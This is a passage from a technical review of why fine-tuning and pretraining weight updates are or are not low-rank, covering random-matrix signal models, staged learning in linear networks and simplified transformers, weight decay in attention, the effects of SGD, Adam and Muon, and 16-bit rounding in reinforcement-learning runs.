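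Fine-tuning on a narrow task can concentrate gradients in far fewer directions. *AdaRankGrad* (Refael, Svirsky and colleagues, 2025) examined the first step of fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. In one feed-forward gradient, the strongest direction held 50% of the energy and the top two held 90%. Because the task has only two possible answers, the loss can push on the network in very few ways, as with the ten-class image task earlier.

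Refael and colleagues also prove that under plain SGD, the gradient of "reversible" layers approaches rank one as training goes on. These are layers whose output is their input multiplied by a matrix that can depend on that input, and they include linear and ReLU layers. Intuitively, SGD removes the error along steep directions of the loss first, so late in training error remains only along the slowest direction.

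Neither result applies to ΔW, which sums the gradients of the whole run. If each step has rank 200, the bound on the sum's rank reaches 4,096 after 21 steps. A rank-one gradient at the end of training does not remove the earlier gradients, which pointed in other directions. Adam's entry-by-entry division can give even a single step a different rank from its gradient. The outer-product argument therefore implies a low-rank ΔW only in very short runs, or where the inputs or errors repeat throughout training.

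### A steady signal adds up faster than noise

A long run can still produce a strong head if some part of the gradient points the same way at every step. The simplest model of this adds two things to an n by n matrix at each step, a fixed rank-one signal of strength s and fresh random noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. After t steps,

$$\Delta W_t = s\,t\; u v^\top + \sigma \sqrt{t}\; Z$$

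where u and v are fixed unit vectors and Z is a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation one. The signal grows in proportion to t and the noise only as its square root, so the largest singular value of the noise is about 2σ√(tn).

The signal is there from the first step, but it does not show in the spectrum straight away. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that a low-rank signal changes the largest singular values of a random matrix only above a critical strength. For a square matrix, that strength is half the largest singular value of the noise, here σ√(tn). The signal therefore becomes visible when

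$$s\,t > \sigma\sqrt{tn} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t > \frac{n\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

From then on, the strongest singular value is about st + nσ²/s. Its energy equals that of all the noise only after n²σ²/s² steps, which is n times as long. With n = 1,000 and s = σ = 1, the model gives:

| Steps | Signal's share of the energy | Strongest singular value, relative to the edge of the noise | Stable rank | k90 |
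|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 250 | about 510 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.7 | 83 | about 510 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 5.1 | 11 | about 495 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 16 | 2 | about 390 |

After 100,000 steps the stable rank has fallen from 250 to 11, while k90 has hardly changed, so the update looks low-rank by the first measure and like noise by the second. The model produces a few large singular values and a full-rank tail, which is roughly what Altaf and Biderman and colleagues found using different measures.

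Real updates differ from the model in that their k90 is often clearly below that of noise, by about a quarter in Altaf's small models, so the tail cannot be pure noise of equal size in every entry. This is probably because the noise is uneven and there are many signals of different strengths. A signal half as strong takes four times as many steps to emerge, so with many signals, the model's head would gain directions as training continues.

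The other, more serious difference is that updates in the one-signal model become more concentrated the longer it runs, while Altaf's longer runs on code gave less concentrated updates, and Biderman and colleagues saw k90 grow with more data. The model's weak point is its assumption of a fixed signal, since the gradient stops pushing in a direction once the transformer has learned what that direction is for. Suppose the signal above stops after 10,000 steps, when its strength is 10,000, and the noise continues. By step 100,000 the critical strength has also reached 10,000, and the signal no longer stands out from the noise.

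Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a model in which the signal does run out. A single matrix learns to imitate a rank-one target uvᵀ by gradient descent from a random start W₀, on unlimited data with uncorrelated inputs. With step size ε between 0 and 1, the weights after t steps are

$$W_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\, W_0 + \big[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\big]\, u v^\top$$

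The random part fades while the target grows, so one singular value eventually detaches from the rest and W ends up with rank one. Subtracting W₀ gives a very different matrix:

$$\Delta W_t = \big[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\big]\,\big(u v^\top - W_0\big)$$

This update contains all of −W₀ in a fixed proportion. It has full rank from the first step, and its spectrum never changes shape. Whether the spectrum has a visible head depends on the size of the initial weights. So this model explains a low-rank W but gives no reason to expect a low-rank ΔW. Gradient descent removes the random initial weights here even without weight decay, because with uncorrelated inputs every leftover random weight increases the loss. With real text, however, directions that the data hardly use can keep their random values.

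When training data are limited and noisy, the signal may also be temporary. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) analyzes a model in which some input directions vary much more than others. Depending on signal strength and how uneven the inputs are, the target's direction never emerges, emerges and stays, or emerges and later disappears. Training picks up the target early along the high-variance directions but keeps fitting noise along the low-variance ones, which can eventually hide the target. This is one possible reason for a tail that keeps filling in during long training, though the model is linear and does not reproduce the heavy-tailed spectra of real networks.

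### Strong patterns come first in linear networks

In the models above, the signal is a single direction. Other theoretical work explains why, when a task has many patterns, a network with several layers would learn them one after another. Most of this work studies linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear function between them.

Zhao and colleagues work with a network y = W²W¹x, where the superscripts number the layers, trained on squared error. The correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs forms a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes, each with a strength s. Suppose each layer carries one mode with a single number, b in one layer and c in the other, so that the network as a whole carries it with strength a = bc. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other one. If b and c are equal, then

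$$\tau\, \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where τ sets the time scale. A mode that the network barely carries grows slowly because a is small. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. In the single-matrix model, by contrast, every direction approaches its target at the same rate from the start.

Solving the equation and subtracting the starting value u₀ gives the theorem of Zhao and colleagues for the change in each mode:

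$$u_f(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0} - u_0$$

The network carries a mode at half strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). With a starting value of 0.01 and τ = 1, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 get there at about 0.75, 1.32 and 2.30. The update of the product W²W¹ changes as follows:

| Time | Change in mode of strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 | Energy in the strongest direction |
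|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 1.87 | 0.35 | 82% |
| 4 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 0.96 | 76% |

At time 1 the update is nearly rank one. By time 4 it has three substantial directions, one for each mode in the task. This account therefore implies that ΔW has low rank early in training and that its rank then rises. Whether the rank is still low at the end depends on the data. A task with a thousand modes of equal strength would produce a thousand substantial directions at once.

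The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The inputs must be at right angles to each other, and the initial weights must have the form

$$W^2_0 = U M^2 O^\top, \qquad W^1_0 = O M^1 V^\top$$

where U and V hold the singular directions of the task, M¹ and M² are diagonal, and O is any orthogonal matrix. Zhao and colleagues describe this as arbitrary orthogonal initialisation, but the arbitrary matrix O cancels when the two layers multiply. The parts that matter, U and V, must already line up with the target's singular directions, which a network at random initialisation has no way of knowing. Without that alignment the modes interact, and the formula no longer holds for each one separately.

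The theorem allows initial weights of any size, but the modes are learned in clearly separate stages only if those weights are small. With a starting value of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the three modes complete half of their change at times of about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.55. They still finish in order, but they overlap so much that the update never passes through a clear rank-one stage.

The theorem also concerns the update of the whole product, not that of a single layer. Zhao and colleagues studied single layers experimentally. In a two-layer network that classified pictures of clothes, a few singular values of ΔW rose ahead of the others under three ways of initializing the weights. Their results for attention layers were mixed, so the pattern does not always carry over to transformers.

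Balzano and colleagues present a result that does bound the update of each layer. A linear network of several d by d matrices is trained on squared error to fit a target of rank r. Each matrix starts as an orthogonal matrix scaled by a small number ε, so all its singular values equal ε. At every step of gradient descent, all but 2r singular values of each weight matrix remain equal to one another, and their directions stay fixed. The number is 2r rather than r because the gradient involves r input directions and r output directions, and the initial matrix maps up to r further input directions to those outputs. In an example with 30 by 30 matrices and a target of rank three, only six singular values changed.

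The remaining d − 2r singular values shrink roughly as ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Without weight decay, they barely change if ε is small or the network is deep, so W keeps its full rank and ΔW has a rank of about 2r. With weight decay, they go to zero, so W becomes low-rank, while ΔW gains d − 2r small, equal singular values that grow towards ε. The same training run can therefore look low-rank or full-rank, depending on whether one measures W or ΔW and which measure of rank one uses.

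The theorem's low-rank result also follows directly from its assumption that the target is low-rank. Nobody knows the rank of what a language model is learning, and a network with nonlinear layers has no single target matrix. Balzano and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers almost nothing beyond deep linear networks.

### One direction at a time in simplified transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with real attention, including the nonlinear softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Their proof requires the attention matrices to be diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the main diagonal, so the number of directions in each matrix equals the number of its nonzero entries. They train only the attention weights, start them at a tiny size α, and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

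An attention head uses its key and query entries only through their products, so the gradient for each entry again contains the other factor. If w measures an entry's size, then dw/dt = wg, where g depends on the loss and stays nearly constant while all the weights are tiny. The entry therefore grows exponentially from its initial size α and reaches about one at time ln(1/α)/g.

Small differences in g therefore turn into large differences in size, especially when the entries start small. For example, if two entries have g equal to 2 and 1 and both start at α = 0.01, the faster one reaches size 1 at time 2.3, when the slower one is at 0.1. If they start at α = 0.000001, the faster one reaches size 1 at time 6.9, when the slower one is at 0.001.

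Once an entry has grown, the network quickly settles at a point where the loss is flat with respect to all the entries in use. The remaining entries have new values of g there, and a new race begins. The theorem describes training as a series of such stages, each lasting a time proportional to ln(1/α). The loss stays on a plateau for most of a stage and drops suddenly at the end. In each stage, at most one head in the network gains one direction, either in its key–query product or in its value–output product. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a single diagonal head to copy another one and already saw some of these steps at α = 0.01.

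The weights start almost at zero in this setting, so W and ΔW are almost the same matrix, and the theorem implies that both gain rank gradually. The theorem does not limit their final rank, because training can go through as many stages as the task requires.

Real training violates nearly every assumption of the theorem. Attention matrices are dense, so their singular directions can turn, unlike those of a diagonal matrix, which are fixed in advance. Initial weights are much larger than the theorem assumes, and the feed-forward layers train at the same time. The theorem excludes the common ReLU function because it is not smooth at zero. It also excludes the usual loss for language models, because the weights can keep growing without converging, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that adding regularisation might fix this. The stages also depend on small weights having small gradients,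 and Adam rescales those gradients.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw stable rank grow gradually in ordinary training, which makes the mechanism plausible outside the theorem's setting. This does not establish the mechanism as the cause, because a steady signal over noise and a slow succession of learned patterns can both give a low stable rank. The stronger evidence is that smaller initial weights gave more concentrated changes, as the theorem implies.

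### Weight decay and the products in attention

Weight decay multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor at each step, so on its own it shrinks the spectrum without changing its shape. But attention multiplies pairs of weight matrices together, and Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) showed in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that decay on both matrices pushes their product towards low rank.

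Write the two matrices as A and B and suppose the loss depends only on ABᵀ, as it does for a head's query and key matrices. The average energy of A and B is never less than the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ, which mathematicians call its nuclear norm:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big) \;\ge\; \|AB^\top\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Weight decay enforces this condition by itself. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, gradient flow gives

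$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -gB - \lambda A, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -g^\top A - \lambda B$$

In the rate of change of AᵀA − BᵀB, the terms with g cancel, leaving

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(A^\top A - B^\top B\big) = -2\lambda\,\big(A^\top A - B^\top B\big)$$

The difference decays exponentially and becomes negligible long before training converges. After that, penalising the squared Frobenius norms of the two matrices is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product.

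A nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank because it subtracts the same amount from every singular value and stops at zero. Kobayashi and colleagues derive this for a two-layer linear network, where weight decay on the layers acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. A mode of strength s ends at s − λ, or at zero if s is below λ. In a single matrix, the same weight decay shrinks the mode to s/(1 + λ). With λ = 1.5, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0 in the two-layer network, but 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 in the single matrix, which keeps all three directions.

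Their experiments used AdamW, for which the exact cancellation does not hold. They measured "pseudo-rank", the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total sum. In a language model with 125 million weights and in a vision transformer, stronger decay on the attention layers lowered the pseudo-rank of the products, and the common value of 0.1 had a noticeable effect compared with no decay. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the paired matrices nearly satisfied the balance condition, and the energy of the factors nearly matched the nuclear norm of the product. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) found a related effect in a two-layer transformer, where strong decay shrank the query and key matrices and aligned their rows.

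Tests on larger models have weakened the case that weight decay produces low rank at ordinary settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained OLMo-2 and Llama-2 models with up to 4 billion weights at several strengths of decay. More decay meant a lower pseudo-rank in all cases. But at the default decay of 0.1, the attention products of the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 models were nearly full-rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–output product close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the value–output rank stayed almost the same up to a decay of 1.0, then collapsed along with performance at higher values.

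The theory does not obviously explain why the two products respond so differently, so a single explanation may not cover a whole attention layer. The cause of the gap between the two studies at 0.1 is also unclear, because they used different models, data and amounts of training.

The argument also fails if the loss depends on more than the product. Some recent models normalise each query and key to a standard size before comparing them. Li (2026) points out in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that the size of the query and key matrices then doesn't affect the output. Ordinary decay only shrinks that size, so it doesn't directly change the shape of the spectrum. Li trained a two-layer transformer of this kind on addition modulo 97. Under ordinary decay, the stable rank of the query and key matrices stayed at about 25. When Li replaced it with a decay that subtracts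 from the singular values, the stable rank fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps. The contrast is large, but the paper is a draft that reports one task and no repeated runs.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tried a similar subtractive decay on language models in *Spectral Weight Decay*. In a 257-million-weight model, it reduced the average entropy effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the loss on held-out text by 1.1%. Ordinary pretraining thus seems to produce a clearly low-rank W only with unusually strong decay or a penalty designed to lower rank.

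All of these experiments measured W. The theory does not carry over to ΔW, because the weight decay that removes weak directions from W also puts part of the random initialization into ΔW. Even in W, the low-rank effect is weaker in the individual matrices than in their product, because multiplication widens the relative gaps between singular values.

Fine-tuning can penalise ΔW without penalising the starting weights. Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification tasks after replacing up to 60% of the training labels at random. They compared a penalty on the nuclear norm of ΔW with one on its energy. The nuclear-norm penalty gave higher accuracy on correctly labelled test data for every task and noise level, by up to 4.6 percentage points. They attribute the gain to lower-rank updates having less capacity to memorise wrong labels.

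## Do SGD and Adam leave updates of different rank?

Most of the theory about why updates concentrate in a few singular directions assumes plain gradient descent, but most people train language models with AdamW. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's past size, without regard to singular directions, so there is good reason to expect it to spread an update over more of them. The most direct comparison in large models found that it does, but the size of the difference is hard to judge because 16-bit rounding erased nearly all of the SGD update before anyone measured it.

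### What Adam's division does to a single step

At the first step, Adam's two running averages contain only one gradient. After the correction for starting at zero, m̂ equals g and ŝ equals g², so apart from weight decay

$$W_1 - W_0 = -\eta\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same distance η, and the gradient decides only the direction.

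The gradient for a single token is an outer product δxᵀ. Taking signs leaves it at rank one, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs:

$$\mathrm{sign}(\delta x^\top) = \mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top$$

With rank two this protection is gone. Take the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + 0.5. Each row is the row above plus one in every entry, so the matrix has rank two at any size. At three by three, the matrix and its signs are

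$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting any row of the sign matrix from the row below it leaves a 2 in one column and zeros elsewhere. The 2 is in a different column each time, so no row is a linear combination of the others. A 1,000 by 1,000 gradient of this kind has rank 2, but Adam's first step has rank 1,000.

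Exact rank exaggerates the change, because the step is still very concentrated by any measure that weights directions by energy. The singular values of the n by n sign matrix are 1/sin((2k − 1)π/2n) for k from 1 to n, and they fall off quickly. At n = 1,000, the top two directions hold 81% of the energy, k90 is 4, k99 is 41 and the stable rank is about 2.5.

Noise in the gradient spreads Adam's step over many more directions. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 gradient has a 100 by 100 block of ones, and every other entry is randomly 0.001 or −0.001. An SGD step has practically all its energy in one direction. After Adam's division, the random entries are as large as those in the block and outnumber them 99 to 1. The block's direction still stands out from the noise, but it holds only about 1% of the energy, and k90 is about 500, compared with 1 for SGD.

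After the first step, Adam divides by √ŝ, the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which is less crude than taking signs. This division does not change the exact rank if each entry of √ŝ is a row scale times a column scale, because dividing by such a matrix is the same as multiplying the gradient by a diagonal matrix on each side. Only the part of the scaling that does not factor this way can create new directions.

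### SGD and AdamW in reinforcement learning

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion, on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the mathematics runs, the models trained on 35,000 problems for about 270 steps. The learning rate was 0.000001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD.

AdamW and SGD performed about equally well. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD when answers were limited to about 3,000 tokens, and 69.5% and 70.0% when the limit was about 8,000. The averages for Qwen3-1.7B differed by up to 2.6 points, with AdamW ahead at one length and SGD at the other. Gaps of this size mean little, because two of the six benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

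To measure rank, Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the final ones, found k99 for each weight matrix, and averaged over all matrices. They also ran SGD with momentum, which keeps Adam's running average of gradients but drops the division, and RMSProp, which keeps only the division.

| Optimiser | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, code | Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles |
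|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| RMSProp | 85.0 | 87.8 | – | – |
| SGD | 26.1 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.9 | 24.5 | – | – |

The puzzles are computer-generated and get harder as the model improves. Those runs lasted 500 steps. According to the text, the difference was smaller for Llama, but the published figures cover only Qwen.

The partial versions point clearly to the division. With it, k99 is at 85 or above, and without it, at about 25. Momentum alone changes almost nothing, which is what the arithmetic leads one to expect. Adding up all the steps of SGD with momentum gives

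$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - \beta^{\,T-t+1}}{1 - \beta}\; g_t$$

With β = 0.9, every gradient except the last few dozen has a weight of nearly ten in this sum. If the gradients were the same in both runs, the update would be almost exactly ten times SGD's, with the same rank.

### Percentages, not counts

The k99 figures in the published table are almost certainly percentages of full rank, although the table gives no unit and the accompanying text describes k99 as a number of singular values. If the figures were counts, AdamW's update to Qwen3-8B would fit into 88 directions out of 4,096, which would be a remarkable result.

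One reason to read the figures as percentages of the maximum rank is that they hardly depend on the size of the model. Qwen3-8B has vectors of 4,096 entries and Qwen3-1.7B has vectors of 2,048, so a count of directions should differ a good deal between them, but AdamW's figures are 88.5 and 87.8. Another reason is that Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had already reported the rank of updates as a percentage of the maximum in an earlier study of released checkpoints, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*.

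Comparing the reported values with a noise baseline is a stronger check. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, k99 for random matrices of Qwen3-8B's shapes is about 77% of full rank for the square query and output matrices, 97% for the key and value matrices (1,024 by 4,096) and 95% for the feed-forward matrices (4,096 by 12,288). The average over a layer is about 90%, compared with about 89% for Qwen3-1.7B. The reported values, 88.5% for Qwen3-8B and 87.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, are slightly below these baselines, and the larger model has the higher value in both cases.

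AdamW's update needed nearly as many directions as noise would, while SGD's needed roughly a quarter of the maximum. That is far fewer than noise would need, but still about 1,070 directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### How much of the gap is rounding?

Mukherjee and colleagues trained in BF16 and counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. In the mathematics run, AdamW changed 8.7% of Qwen3-8B's weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%.

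A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, so a matrix with N nonzero entries has rank at most N. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700, so the update's rank is at most 41% of the maximum, even if the SGD update would have had a higher rank in exact arithmetic. The true limit is probably lower, because some of the changes share a row and the rank cannot exceed the number of rows that contain a change. The table gives this number of rows for changes scattered at random over one query matrix.

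| Run with SGD | Share of weights changed | Changes per query matrix | Rows with a change, if scattered at random | Reported k99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.01% | about 1,700 | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.06% | about 2,500 | 71% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 0.06% | about 2,500 | 71% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 0.16% | about 6,700 | 96% | 26% |

Rounding alone could produce most of the drop for Qwen3-8B. In the smaller model, k99 stays near 25% even though there are enough changes to reach most rows, so the number of entries that survive rounding does not explain that value.

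Two explanations remain, and the published figures cannot distinguish between them. SGD's large gradients may cluster in a few rows and columns, so that the update really is concentrated there. Alternatively, a few changes may be much bigger than the rest because of rounding. BF16 numbers are spaced further apart at larger magnitudes, so the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.2 is eight times that for a weight of 0.02 and carries 64 times the energy. A handful of changes to large weights could then hold most of an update's energy, and k99 would mostly reflect those changes.

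Rounding erased so much of SGD's update because its steps were small. AdamW's effective learning rate for a weight is η divided by √ŝ, and in a GRPO run on code it was between 1 and 10 for most weights. SGD used a rate of 0.1 for every weight. For the same gradient, SGD therefore moved a typical weight 10 to 100 times less, and only weights with unusually large gradients moved enough to change after rounding. SGD with a rate of 1 reached a similar final reward, so SGD can take larger steps that lose less to rounding, but the rank figures come from runs at 0.1.

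Rounding also distorts AdamW's figure, but the opposite way. If the true update had rank one, with all entries equally large, and rounding kept a random 8.7% of them, the surviving entries would have 8.7% of the original energy, but their component along the original direction would have only 0.0871², or 0.76%. The strongest direction would then have 8.7% of the remaining energy, and everything else would look like noise. The k99 of such an update would be near the noise value, as the measured one is. An AdamW update that was quite concentrated in 32 bits could therefore look spread out in 16.

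These runs support the claim that Adam's division makes the released weights less concentrated after reinforcement learning, but they are much weaker evidence about the updates the optimisers computed. Repeating the runs with 32-bit weights, as Altaf did for fine-tuning, would remove both distortions.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for other kinds of training. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the running average of earlier ones at step 50 of two AdamW runs on Qwen3-1.7B. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. When successive gradients have almost nothing in common, Adam's division amplifies mostly noise. With gradients as consistent as those in the supervised run, a few directions should build up quickly under either optimiser, and the difference in rank between SGD and Adam could be much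 smaller.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that dividing by √ŝ matters less in reinforcement learning, because the standard deviation of √ŝ across weights was 22 times smaller there. But the gradients were smaller too, so the spread relative to their size may not have shrunk as much. AdamW's effective learning rates in the GRPO run ranged from about 0.1 to 100, a roughly thousandfold difference between weights. The division may not have helped accuracy, but it could still have changed the rank considerably.

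### Comparisons in pretraining

Zhao and colleagues state that cumulative updates follow a low-rank path in many networks, including transformers, and under several optimisers, including SGD and Adam. However, they tested the range of networks and the range of optimisers separately. They compared SGD, Adam and Adadelta (which, like Adam, scales each weight's update by its gradient history) on a multilayer perceptron, a small network with no attention. They plot the singular values from this comparison but give no numerical ranks. They trained all their GPT-2 models with AdamW.

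Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with both optimizers, but they measured the products of its attention matrices rather than the individual matrices. A comparison of AdamW and SGD in a 51-million-weight language model concerns the path of training, not the rank of any single matrix's update.

One reason for the shortage is that SGD trains language models badly. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, left SGD out of their language-model experiments for this reason but kept it for images. If the rank of an update grows as the network learns more, an SGD run stuck at a high loss will have a low-rank update simply because it has learned little. A fair test would compare the optimisers at the same loss, but SGD may need far more steps to reach it, or may never reach it.

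### Muon makes the directions of each step equal

Muon is a useful contrast because it works on singular values directly. It keeps a running average M of the gradients, takes its singular value decomposition, and throws the singular values away:

$$M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top$$

Muon gives every direction with a nonzero singular value the same strength, though practical versions use a fast approximation that makes the strengths only roughly equal. If a gradient average has ten singular values of 10 and 990 of 1, the top ten directions hold about half the energy of an SGD step but 1% of the energy of an exact Muon step.

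Muon equalises the singular values of the averaged gradient, while Adam equalises the magnitudes of its entries. Adam's first step made the rank-two matrix from earlier full-rank, whereas an exact Muon step would keep it at rank two, with two equal singular values. Muon cannot add directions that the averaged gradient lacks, but in practice that average contains noise in every direction, and Muon scales the weakest directions up to match the strongest.

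Flat steps need not add up to a flat total, because directions that recur from step to step still outgrow those that vary.

Ruan and colleagues measured the rank of features, the vectors that a trained network computes for its inputs. They stacked the vectors from each layer into a matrix and used the entropy effective rank with energy shares. The averages over 12 layers were:

| Model | Adam | SGD | Muon |
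|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, web text | 11.1 | – | 16.0 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

Muon gives the most varied features in both models. In the vision transformer, SGD gives more varied features than Adam, whereas in reinforcement learning SGD's updates were more concentrated than Adam's. These results are compatible because a concentrated update can still leave a network with varied features, and the tasks also differ. The SGD-trained vision transformer transferred less well to new tasks than the Adam-trained one.

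They also prove a result about a one-layer classifier, and the rank of its update can be worked out too. The classes fall into m groups of n. Each input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b of its own. The weights start at zero, so the trained matrix equals the cumulative update. Training uses infinitely small steps and no momentum, so Adam uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The optimisers are compared when each first reaches a given loss.

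The class scores then have two kinds of singular value, one for telling groups apart and one for telling classes within a group apart. The ratio of the first to the second is

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 n + b^2}}{b}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1 + \frac{a n}{b}$$

With 100 groups of 100 classes and a = b, the ratios are about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam, which give the scores effective ranks of about 1,960 and 109, out of a possible 9,999. Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon's effective rank is also higher than gradient descent's, except at extremely low loss. Their theorem does not show whether Adam's is higher or lower than gradient descent's.

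The weights have a different spectrum from the scores. Under Muon, all 9,999 nonzero singular values of the update are equal. Under Adam, one direction holds 99.9% of the energy because the sign matrix is −1 nearly everywhere. This direction is the only part of the update that doesn't affect the prediction, since it raises or lowers all the class scores together. Adam's update has a stable rank of almost exactly one with this direction and an effective rank of about 1,960 without it. Someone who measured only the stable rank would wrongly conclude that Adam had learned a single pattern.

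In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse another one-layer model that starts at zero. The model stores facts, each linking a query to an answer, and some facts appear far more often than others. They prove that, when the answers have no noise, the loss on a fact of frequency p is proportional to 1/(pt) after t steps of gradient descent. Under Muon, the loss on every fact falls at the same exponential rate.

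These rates imply that gradient descent leaves a more concentrated update than Muon. The queries and answers are all orthogonal to one another, so each fact has its own singular direction, with a singular value roughly equal to the gap between the right answer's score and the others. That gap grows like the negative logarithm of the loss. Once two facts are well learned under gradient descent, one that is 100 times rarer has a singular value lower by about ln 100, or 4.6, while under Muon the two values are nearly equal. Even under gradient descent, though, if the common fact's singular value has reached 20, the rare one's is already above 15.

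The difference can also disappear when training runs to the end. In *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) study learning a matrix U so that UUᵀ = M for a fixed target M. The difficulty depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M. They prove that the number of steps does not depend on κ for Muon without momentum, but is proportional to κ for gradient descent, even when U has no spare columns. For sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, they construct cases that need at least (κ − 1)/4 steps.

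With κ = 1,000, gradient descent learns the strong directions of the target long before the weak ones, so a measurement halfway through would find a product of low effective rank. Muon would learn all the directions at once. Both end at the same M, with the same rank. In this problem the optimiser affects only how soon the weak directions appear, so a difference in rank between two unfinished runs may reflect how far each has progressed. Ma and colleagues also cite two papers from 2025 that found a more even spectrum of singular values under Muon than under Adam.

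## Does training follow a low-dimensional path?

The rank of ΔW depends only on a matrix's initial and final weights, but researchers have also studied the path between them. The checkpoints of a single run often lie close to a line, even in a space with millions of dimensions. But a path made of random steps looks almost as simple by the same measure, so a low-dimensional path means little without a comparison to a random one.

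### How to measure a path

Write θ for the weights of a model, or of one of its layers, as one long vector. The stacked differences between T checkpoints and the start, introduced in the first section, then decompose as

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} \theta(1)-\theta(0) \\ \vdots \\ \theta(T)-\theta(0) \end{pmatrix} = \sum_k s_k\, a_k b_k^\top, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Each b is a direction in weight space. ρ₁ is the share of the total squared displacement along the strongest direction, or first component. If ρ₁ is 100%, every checkpoint lies on one straight line through the starting weights.

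Many researchers first centre X by subtracting the average row from every row, which turns the method into standard principal component analysis (PCA). The shares then describe how the checkpoints vary around their average rather than how far they are from the start, and the first share is usually lower.

The dimension of the path does not determine the rank of ΔW, and weight decay gives a clear example. Take the 2 by 2 starting matrix from the first section and let weight decay shrink it to three quarters and then to half of its size:

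$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.25 & 0 & -0.75 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of X is twice the first, so the path has one dimension, but ΔW is a multiple of W₀ and has rank two.

### One direction in a 51-million-weight model

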